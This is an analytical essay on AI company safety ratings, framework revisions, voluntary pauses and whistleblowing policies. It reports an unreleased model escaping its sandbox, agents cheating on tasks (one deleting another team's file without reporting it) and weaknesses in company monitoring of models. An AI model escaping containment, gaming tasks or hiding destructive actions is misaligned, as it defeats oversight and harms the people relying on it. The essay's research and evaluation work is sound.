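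Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous. If crossing a threshold means expensive safeguards or a pause, a company will be tempted to find that its model is just below the threshold. Without that penalty, Anthropic may be more candid in its Risk Reports. This is a serious argument for separating assessing risk from deciding what to do about it, though it would apply to almost any rule with consequences.

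The Future of Life Institute's panel called the changes a "moving goalpost". This is fair, because Anthropic removed its commitment to pause before it had to pause, and it acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears, in which it stops and others race ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, similarly complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has replaced barriers to releasing a model with arguments that the company itself finds reasonable.

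Anthropic had never fully defined its fourth and fifth safety levels, so it could have kept its promise to pause and defined them in a way that was easy to meet. It says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Weakening a promise openly is better for anyone tracking what companies have promised, but it still reduces what the company has to do, just as weakening it covertly would.

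People also disagree about how firm the promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that the company is responsible for that impression. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that Anthropic employees had told them on more than a dozen occasions that the policy did bind the company, and that outsiders should hold it to account.

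Williams and Freund were less troubled than some critics when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, because they had already thought the company was unlikely to pause. If they are right, dropping the promise changed Anthropic's likely behaviour less than the change in wording suggests. But a public promise can change what a company is willing to do, since breaking it would be embarrassing and might attract regulators. Nobody can now observe whether Anthropic would have kept its promise to pause.

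### Pauses by companies that had weakened their promises

On 18 August 2026, soon after the panel's criticism, OpenAI announced that it was slowing development. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a model. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it was also responding to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

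The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development at that threshold. So the August slowdown is at least consistent with OpenAI's written policy, and it shows that a threshold can influence a company's decisions even when the framework has loopholes.

The next pause, from 20 September to 1 October, was broader. OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. That November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the episode and the new rules the company had introduced. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI also requires a review before its staff start using a new model. The institute had recommended a change of this kind in July.

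Anthropic followed on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it would delay training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

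Nobody had forced Anthropic to delay, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's recent measures as voluntary first steps toward rules he wants for everyone. He still considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable.

Two of the four companies have paused some of their most important work while their competitors carried on. These pauses are evidence that companies may still pause after weakening their texts to drop the promise to do so. They also suggest that the collective action problem prevents only unilateral pauses long enough to make a company lose its position.

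But they are weak evidence that the companies would do what the old commitments required. OpenAI's September pause lasted less than two weeks and came after its containment had already failed. Anthropic's pause is longer, but the company chose the length itself and can end it whenever it decides its safeguards are good enough. The old commitments were meant for a harder case, in which the safeguards are not ready, nobody knows when they will be, and a competitor is about to release something similar.

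Anthropic also recommends more than it plans to do alone. Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait.

OpenAI may be moving toward a firmer written rule. It said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this. If it makes these documents a binding condition for its own training runs, with no exception based on what competitors do, that commitment would be stronger than anything in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework.

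## Where the ratings agree, where they clash and what they cannot see

In 2025 all four ratings put Anthropic first among the five companies they had in common. They agreed less about the other four, and the AI Safety Index and SaferAI changed their ratings of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in opposite directions. Evidence from inside Anthropic has since shown that every rater can miss the same problem, because they all depend mainly on what companies choose to publish.

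### How closely the rankings match

The table ranks the five companies by score. The transparency index's results came out in December 2025 but cover flagship models as of May 2025.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Transparency index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
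| xAI | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Meta | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The first two columns make the best comparison, since the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI released their results on the same day, as Semafor noted. A rank correlation measures how well two orders match, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. Here the companies' ranks differ by 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2 places. The squares of these differences add up to 6, so the correlation is:

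1 − (6 × 6) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.7

Even a correlation this high is weak evidence of agreement with only five companies. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 match SaferAI's ranking at least this closely, so a random order would do so about 12% of the time. Leaving out Anthropic lowers the correlation to 0.4.

SaferAI ranked Meta ahead of Google DeepMind and xAI, while the AI Safety Index ranked it behind both. The two ratings agree on the order of every other pair of companies.

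The correlations between the other ratings range from 0.7 to 1, with AI Lab Watch and the transparency index ranking the companies in the same order. The ratings agreed much less a year earlier. In May 2024 the transparency index ranked Meta first, followed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That December the AI Safety Index ranked Anthropic first and Meta last of the four. The correlation between the two indexes was −0.4, compared with 0.8 for the same four companies in 2025.

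Part of the reason is that Meta disclosed less about its newer model. But the 2025 transparency index covers more of the AI Safety Index's subjects, such as whistleblower protection, which may be part of why the two ratings agree more.

### Shared sources

Some of the agreement arises because the ratings draw on one another. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute imported SaferAI's assessment of each company's framework and used AI Lab Watch's tracker of safety research as evidence for Existential Safety. For Current Harms, it used two benchmarks from the Stanford centre that runs the transparency index. The Future of Life Institute's first edition, *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), used the transparency index as one of five indicators under Transparency and Communication.

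The panel's grades for Safety Frameworks in July 2025 look much like SaferAI's scores. Anthropic and OpenAI, which SaferAI scored at 35% and 33%, each got a C. Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI, which it scored at 22%, 20% and 18%, each got a D+. Citing both results as independent findings about the frameworks counts much of the same evidence twice.

The overall rankings depend less on this borrowing. Without the Safety Frameworks domain, the AI Safety Index still puts the five companies in the same order, and its correlation with SaferAI's ratings is still 0.7. The panel also disagreed with an imported score in 2024, when it gave Meta an F for Transparency and Communication, the lowest grade in that domain, although Meta's imported transparency score was higher than those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

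All four raters rely on company documents, which is a more serious form of dependence. This could explain why AI Lab Watch and the transparency index ranked companies in the same order despite their very different aims. If so, their agreement is good evidence about which companies publish most, but weaker evidence about which are most careful.

### Opposite directions in the first half of 2025

OpenAI, Meta and xAI rose in both the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings between late 2024 and July 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind rose in the index but fell in SaferAI's ratings.

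Different starting dates might explain some of the disagreement. SaferAI published its first scores shortly before Anthropic relaxed several rules in version 2.0 of its policy, and the first AI Safety Index came out about two months after that change. SaferAI's comparison therefore includes the loosening, but the index's probably doesn't. The dates can't explain the disagreement over Google DeepMind, though, because its first framework predates both initial rounds.

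The difference in coverage partly explains why the AI Safety Index rose while SaferAI's ratings fell. Nearly all of the rise in these two companies' overall index scores came from Governance and Information Sharing, which SaferAI does not cover. But coverage does not explain why the index's grades for frameworks also rose for both companies while SaferAI's fell.

The disagreement between the two raters must come mostly from how each judged the companies in 2024, before both changed their methods. SaferAI, for instance, gave credit that year for work described outside the frameworks, including the red-teaming that TIME mentioned in its report on the first round. Changes to the companies' frameworks during this period can't explain the disagreement, because the panel was reading SaferAI's own assessment of the July texts. The disagreement is therefore poor evidence for either improvement or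 decline.

The next round, in December 2025, is more useful because the panel was by then scoring the frameworks itself. It raised Anthropic's and OpenAI's framework scores by about half a point, although SaferAI's records show that neither company had changed its framework since July. Both series are needed to see that the increases must reflect a change in the panel's marking or in the other evidence it considered.

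The two raters disagreed about Google DeepMind's framework after the company revised it to cover more risks. The panel raised its score by almost a full point, while SaferAI also found several weaker commitments and left the total unchanged. SaferAI's assessment is more relevant to whether commitments have become stronger, because a company can cover more risks without committing to do much about them.

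### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. A team at the MIT Sloan School of Management compared ratings from five prominent ESG agencies and found an average correlation of 0.61. Credit ratings agree much more closely. The six correlations among the AI ratings in 2025 average 0.78, but that figure is based on only five companies, two of which were far behind the leader in every rating.

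*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2019) divided the disagreement among ESG agencies into three parts. Scope is the range of subjects an agency covers. Measurement is how it assesses a subject that other agencies also cover, for instance by counting lawsuits instead of reading a company's policy. Weight is how much each subject counts toward the total. The paper sorted hundreds of the agencies' indicators into common categories and attributed 56% of the disagreement to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weight.

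Nobody can calculate such percentages for five AI companies, but the same distinction helps explain some disagreements. Scope explains why the two ratings put Meta and xAI in a different order. In July 2025 xAI was ahead in the AI Safety Index because of things like its corporate form, which SaferAI did not score. Without the Governance and Information Sharing domains, Meta would have averaged about 1.1 and xAI about 0.8. The index's order would then match SaferAI's except that Meta and Google DeepMind would be swapped, and the correlation between the two would rise to 0.9.

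The disagreement over the remaining pair depends partly on how SaferAI weights its four dimensions. Meta did better than Google DeepMind on SaferAI's criteria for identifying and analysing risks, but much worse on treating them. The two companies would tie if risk treatment counted for roughly 36% of SaferAI's total instead of a quarter, and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally. In the AI Safety Index, Google DeepMind's grade was at least as good as Meta's in every domain, so hardly any choice of weights would put Meta ahead.

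The most important disagreements here come from measurement, because they affect what raters conclude about the same commitment. Raters disagreed about Google DeepMind's revised framework, for example, and SaferAI's own scores for Meta's unchanged promise to halt development differed by 40 percentage points. Rescoring a few important clauses would probably resolve more disagreements than debating how much weight a rating should give existential risk, although that debate gets more attention.

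Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", meaning an agency's overall opinion of a company influences how it scores the company on particular subjects. AI raters could easily have the same bias. A panellist who trusts Anthropic might read an ambiguous clause in its framework more generously than the same clause in xAI's. Anthropic's first place in all four ratings is consistent with this bias, but also with Anthropic doing more on safety.

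SaferAI's data could be used to test whether knowing a company's name affects its score. Stelling and colleagues published supporting quotations for 780 combinations of company and criterion. Someone could remove the company names, ask new scorers to mark the quotations, and see whether the leaders' advantage shrinks. AI experts would recognise some of the wording, so it may be better to use scorers from aviation or banking, who might not.

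Requiring all raters to use one method would be the wrong way to resolve their disagreements. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that standardising ESG ratings would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate. They also find that noisy ESG scores still contain useful information, especially about stock returns. AI ratings have no equivalent of stock returns to test them against. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, 2025) makes the related point that credit ratings have a single measurable outcome, which ESG ratings lack. Credit agencies can eventually see which borrowers defaulted, whereas AI safety raters cannot wait for a catastrophe to test their ratings.

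### What companies know and raters don't

The nearest substitute for an outcome is evidence from inside a company. For example, Anthropic built filters under its safety policy to block help with biological weapons. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how these filters were off for 11 months for contractors' conversations with the models, 133 million exchanges in all. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in August 2026 and downgraded a verdict from its February report.

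Contractors are presumably less dangerous than anonymous customers, since Anthropic can find out who they are. Still, a rating of conduct should detect this kind of lapse, and none did. The latest AI Safety Index came out a month before Anthropic disclosed the gap. A future edition could lower Anthropic's score for it, but that would partly penalize the company for telling the public.

METR's reviewers could see more than the raters. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read an internal version of the August report. They assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

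The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led the reviewers to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has a detailed appendix on this monitoring, including a list of its limitations. But an AI Safety Index panellist who read all of it carefully could still give Anthropic too much credit on the index's indicator for monitoring and controlling models in internal use.

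The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of it, though Jurkovic and colleagues say the company redacted nothing and they did not change their conclusions. The review also covers only Anthropic, and monitoring at OpenAI or Google DeepMind might be worse, so the finding is a reason to trust Anthropic's grades less but not to rank the company lower.

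METR had much more access for its next assessment, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A doubling in the speed of progress is one test for the threshold at which Anthropic's strictest remaining commitments apply. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

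The public statement suggested a more comfortable margin than Anthropic's own analysis supported, though it was not false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. A rater with only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

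Readers still have to take much of METR's judgement on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep information from competitors. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and describe in general terms what they covered.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company to provide real oversight, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In financial auditing, these would be serious conflicts of interest. METR nevertheless published conclusions unwelcome to Anthropic, which is some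 evidence of independence. METR's lack of authority is a harder criticism to answer, because a company that dislikes a review can decline the next one.

Access like this could eventually support a repeated rating. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally, and says redactions mostly did not affect its conclusions. If METR repeated the pilot with the same companies and questions, it could measure changes in practice that neither a panel nor a checklist can detect.

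### How often models cheat

Outsiders can also test models directly. The AI security start-up Gray Swan launched a public record of such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. The tracker includes a measure of reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to get a good score on a task. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. The tasks are ordinary, but in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) presents such cheating as a warning about how models may act when more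 is at stake.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Among Google's models, the rate was 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

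How well these results match the company ratings depends on which Google model is used. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the AI Safety Index, and xAI is far behind. With Gemini 4 Neon representing Google, the same three companies also do better than xAI on cheating, and the rank correlation between the four companies' cheating results and their July 2026 index scores is 0.8. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google comes last on cheating and the correlation falls to 0.6. The gap between the two Google models is also larger than the gap between Gemini 4 Neon and Grok 4.7, so a single grade for Google is a poor guide to how any particular Google model will behave. The index mostly assesses flagship models, but customers may use smaller, cheaper ones.

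A study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, put the top two companies in a different order. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, gives cheating rates of 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models and 7.8% and 9.1% for two Anthropic models.

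The studies don't necessarily conflict. AISI tested earlier models on a different kind of task, and OpenAI may have reduced cheating in its newer ones. Part of the difference in AISI's results could also be due to chance. With about 475 runs per model, the gap of 2.3 points between the closest OpenAI and Anthropic models is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 2 points. AISI also treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. The two studies therefore give no firm basis for saying which company's models cheat less in general.

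Behaviour tests also rarely show whether a company has kept its promises. Gray Swan found that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of defeating GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and a 5.7% chance of defeating Gemini 4 Neon's. A company could promise in its framework to keep this figure below a stated limit, and outsiders could then check it after every release. But none of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI scored in 2025 set a proper limit of this kind, so testers had no such commitment to compare their results with.

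## What could have caused the changes that are real

Some of the changes since 2023 are real however they were scored. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, up from three before the Seoul summit. OpenAI and Anthropic have published whistleblowing policies, and more companies report testing their models for dangerous capabilities. Judging by the dates, the Seoul deadline led to some of the first frameworks, a scandal led to OpenAI's whistleblowing policy, and law probably led to some of the framework revisions since mid-2025. Ratings have changed what companies disclose, but there is much less evidence that they have changed how companies build or test models.

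The cause matters because the depth of a change depends on what the company would have done anyway. Voluntary pressure has worked if a company publishes a framework because it promised to or because a bad grade embarrassed it, but not if it publishes one because the law requires it, since it would then have done so without any promise.

### Who answers the questionnaire

The AI Safety Index has had its most visible effect on participation in the index itself.

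| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Declined | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| Anthropic | Sent links | No | Answered | Answered |
| Google DeepMind | Sent links | No | Answered | Answered |
| Meta | Sent links | No | No | Answered |
| xAI | Answered | Answered | Answered | No |
| Z.ai | Answered | Answered | Answered | Answered |
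| DeepSeek | – | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | No | No |
| Mistral | – | – | – | No |

Among the six companies in every edition, the number that answered rose from two to five and stayed there. No company added later has answered. The institute's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), presents the five participants of December 2025 as a first, but only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new.

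Companies would not have given these answers without the index, so it is part of the cause. It is less clear why more companies chose to answer. The first edition penalised companies for not engaging, and the institute then made the survey less than half as long. Either may have encouraged more companies to respond.

The companies did not become more cooperative with raters in general. In 2025, Anthropic answered the Future of Life Institute for the first time, but both Anthropic and Mistral stopped writing their own reports for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Companies can also easily stop participating, as xAI did in 2026, or participate only in part, as Z.ai did that year when it skipped the section on whistleblowing.

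### Whistleblowing policies

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish their full whistleblowing policies, which set out how staff can report wrongdoing and what protects them if they do. By mid-2026, only Anthropic had published one.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May to July 2024 | Public row over OpenAI's agreements with staff |
| October 2024 | OpenAI publishes its policy |
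| December 2024 | First AI Safety Index |
| July 2025 | The institute asks four companies to publish; a separate campaign begins |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| November 2025 | The institute records Anthropic's plan to share more publicly |
| December 2025 | Anthropic publishes a policy |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect; OpenAI updates its policy |

The index cannot have caused OpenAI's decision to publish its whistleblowing policy, which came two months before the first edition. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, insiders had complained that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before going to regulators. OpenAI denied trying to prevent such reports, but published the policy a few months later. AI Lab Watch was already scoring whistleblower policies by then, but it had attracted little public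 attention, so the scandal over the agreements is a much more likely cause.

Anthropic's decision is easier to attribute to the institute's request. It came five months after the request, and Anthropic had told the institute in a survey response that it had a non-public policy and expected to share more "in the near future" (Future of Life Institute, 2025). But the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, started its own campaign for publication in the same month as the request, so the effects of the two cannot be separated by date. More than 35 people and groups signed on to the campaign. The two sources of pressure are also not fully independent, because AIWI supports the institute's research on whistleblowing policies.

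AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credits Anthropic with being the first to publish its policy "without regulatory or scandal-driven pressure". That seems to understate the regulatory pressure. SB 53, which took effect about two weeks later, requires an internal channel through which staff can anonymously report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law. However, the provisions that the Future of Life Institute lists require only the channel and protection from retaliation, not publication of the policy. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer, since it lists posting the policy on a company's website as one example of a healthy risk culture.

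It is also unclear what changed inside Anthropic. By 2024, before the institute graded anyone, it had already formalised an internal policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework. The document it published covers only those breaches, and its policies on other misconduct remained private. Publication still lets outsiders criticise the protections, and Anthropic promised to monitor compliance with the policy, a commitment AIWI considers a first among frontier developers. If Anthropic reports the results, they will provide better evidence of whether its practice changed.

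OpenAI updated its whistleblower policy the following month. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that the update followed similar steps by Anthropic and suggests that it could put pressure on other companies. Competition for a good reputation is a plausible cause, but so is SB 53, which had just taken effect.

The institute's Max Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that companies were taking the index more seriously, and cited Google's greater openness about whistleblowing. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Google did disclose more. The institute now rates the quality of Google's whistleblowing policy at 5.6 out of 10, based largely on survey answers, and Anthropic's published policy at 5.7. Google may have had the same protections for years, so neither the disclosure nor the score shows that the index improved its policy. A statement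 from Google crediting the index would help, though Google also has a reason to please the institute that rates it.

Pressure can also provoke resistance. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

### What a convincing test looks like

Researchers have stronger evidence on ratings in other industries. In *Shamed and Able* (2007), Chatterji and Toffel studied how American companies responded to environmental ratings from KLD, an agency whose research guides socially responsible investors. KLD added the members of two broad stock indexes to its coverage in 2001 and 2003. It didn't choose the new companies for their environmental conduct, and they had no say in being rated, so Chatterji and Toffel could compare them with companies that KLD never rated.

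The sample had 653 companies and covered 1999 to 2004. Chatterji and Toffel measured toxic emissions and penalties for breaking federal environmental rules, using data that came from regulators instead of from KLD's ratings. In simplified form, they estimated:

effect of a poor rating = change among poorly rated companies − change among unrated companies

Subtracting the change at unrated companies removes the effect of anything that affected all companies, such as new technology. Poorly rated companies cut their emissions by 0.64 log points more than unrated ones, or about a sixth of a standard deviation. Their penalty rate fell to 43% below what the unrated companies' trend would predict. Companies with mixed or good ratings improved less than the poorly rated ones.

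Nearly all of the response came from companies that emitted more per dollar of revenue than was typical for their industry. These companies presumably had cheaper ways to improve. The study found no clear response among cleaner companies, even those that KLD rated poorly. The published article, *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010), also proposed that companies respond more when they expect to benefit more from improving.

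The design assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the ratings. Their emissions trends were similar before the expansion, but their penalty trends were similar only when Chatterji and Toffel dropped seven unusual companies. Ratings may also influence unrated companies, a possibility that *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* explores. If unrated companies clean up because their peers are being rated, the subtraction understates the effect.

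The AI ratings have almost none of these advantages. The AI Safety Index covers nine companies, chosen because they are prominent developers. There is little record of their practices before the ratings began, and the institute usually measures improvement with the same grades that may have caused it.

Safety frameworks allow a crude comparison between rated and unrated companies. Seventeen of the twenty companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments had no framework before the summit. SaferAI or the Future of Life Institute rated four of these in 2024: Meta, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu. Two of the four later appeared on METR's list of companies with published frameworks, as did seven of the other thirteen (54 percent). Companies clearly didn't need a bad grade to publish a framework, but the groups are too small and too different to rule out an effect from the ratings. Some of the seven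 may also have published before either rating existed.

If the environmental result carries over to AI, ratings should most affect poorly rated companies that have cheap improvements available. xAI fits this pattern, as it released its first model card in August 2025, the month after the institute asked it to publish its safety tests. DeepSeek received a similar request and a lower grade, but the institute was still asking it for basic model evaluations that December.

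Disclosure of system prompts is another test of whether the index changes what companies do, because publishing them takes little effort and the index has tracked it since July 2025. A year later, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta still disclosed none. Anthropic had started in August 2024, before the first index. xAI started after unauthorised changes to its prompts had led its Grok model to censor political content and later to make racially charged statements. Embarrassment over a particular failure seems to have led xAI to publish its prompts, which a general grade had not led OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta to do.

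The institute could run a better test by randomising its advice. In July 2025 it made 19 recommendations to individual companies. It could publish a random half of such a list and hold back the rest for one edition. Someone who doesn't know which recommendations were published could then check how many from each half the companies adopted. This would delay some useful advice, so the institute would have to exclude anything urgent from the test. One edition would provide too few cases for a firm answer, but several might be enough.

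### Deadlines and legal duties

The next table sets the main framework changes beside the deadlines and laws that might explain them.

| Framework change | Nearby deadline or law |
|---|---|
| First frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, September 2023 to May 2024 | None of those below |
| First versions from Meta and xAI, early February 2025 | Seoul deadline, 10 February 2025 |
| OpenAI's second version, April 2025 | EU Code still in draft |
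| New versions from xAI and Google DeepMind, August and September 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025 |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 |
| Meta adds loss of control, between December 2025 and July 2026 | SB 53 in effect; EU enforcement due in August 2026 |

The leading companies' first frameworks came too early for the Seoul deadline or these laws to have directly caused them, and before SaferAI or the Future of Life Institute had graded any company. This is the best evidence in the record that companies sometimes adopt a substantial new practice without a legal duty or a bad grade.

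The timing strongly suggests that the Seoul promise influenced Meta and xAI. But Mistral and Zhipu missed the deadline, so a deadline alone is not enough. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never signed and have no frameworks. This does not prove that signing leads companies to publish a framework, because companies willing to publish one were also more likely to sign.

From mid-2025, legal requirements are a stronger rival explanation for the changes. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, so when a company it covers publishes one, that is no longer good evidence of voluntary commitment. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act only in December 2025, so companies could have revised their 2025 frameworks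 in anticipation of it, but not because it already bound them.

The content of the revisions is better evidence of their cause than their dates are. The EU Code requires signatories to address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework soon after the Code appeared, and Meta later added loss of control. These changes look like preparation for European rules, although Meta had not signed the Code as of December 2025.

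Other revisions went the opposite way. Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its framework after the Code was in place, and OpenAI did not restore persuasion to the list of risks it had removed it from in April 2025. Companies can use a separate document to comply with the law, so their voluntary frameworks need not match the Code. Mistral, the company most obviously subject to European law, still had no framework in mid-2026. Legal pressure may have its main effect on Mistral only after enforcement begins, and only if its models are powerful enough to fall under the strictest duties.

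Voluntary practices can also lead to laws. Anthropic supported SB 53, which made compulsory something that it and its main competitors already did. The law mostly makes the practice harder for those companies to abandon, though it may also make other companies adopt a practice they would never have chosen.

Law might even have contributed to weaker promises. SB 53 makes it risky for a company to break its own framework, and Anthropic gave up its unilateral pause commitment less than two months after the law took effect. But Anthropic gave other reasons, and OpenAI had allowed itself to respond to competitors before SB 53 became law.

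External audits will be harder to interpret from now on because an Illinois law, SB 315, includes independent audit requirements, which the institute's panel welcomed. If companies start commissioning audits after those requirements apply, a higher grade will show that they comply with the law but will be weak evidence of what they would have done voluntarily.

### More capable models and rising standards

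Companies may also test more because their models have become more dangerous. If a model crosses a threshold in a safety framework, the company has to do more to keep the same promises. For example, Anthropic's activation of stronger protections in May 2025 suggests that its 2023 promise had some substance, but not that its promises became stronger afterwards.

More capable models can also give a company commercial and legal reasons to test its next model carefully, whatever its framework promises. The institute's 2026 edition describes how Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working exploits, some for less than $50 a run. When Anthropic released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, that June, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days on national security grounds.

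Capability alone cannot explain the timing at xAI, because its models probably did not become much more dangerous in the few weeks between the release of Grok 4 and its first model card. Public criticism, the institute's request and the new European duties all came in the same short period, so any of them could have contributed.

Rising capability also affects the grades themselves. Let *h* be the chance that a model would cause a catastrophe without safeguards, and *s* the share of that risk that the safeguards remove. Then:

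remaining risk = *h* × (1 − *s*)

Suppose *h* is 2 percent and a company's safeguards remove half of it, leaving 1 percent. If a later model raises *h* to 10 percent and the safeguards stay the same, the remaining risk is 5 percent. A grader who judges companies by the remaining risk should then lower the grade, even though the company's practices have not changed. The grade should still be lower than at the start if the company improves its safeguards to remove 80 percent of the risk, because the remaining 2 percent is twice the original amount.

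These numbers are invented, but some panellists reason similarly. Stuart Russell wants companies to prove that the annual risk of losing control is below one in a hundred million, which he compares to the requirements for nuclear reactors. Under a fixed limit, a company that builds a more dangerous model needs better safeguards to earn the same grade.

This could partly explain why Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades for Risk Assessment fell in July 2026, even though the institute found that the leading companies had maintained their documented testing processes. Omissions that the panel had already criticised in the previous edition matter more when models are more capable. The panel may also have become stricter for other reasons, or the tests may have become worse. The published grades are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

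Panellists could show the difference by giving two grades, one for how the company's practices had changed since the previous edition and one for whether they were enough for its current models. In the example above, the company with better safeguards would get a higher first grade and a lower second grade.
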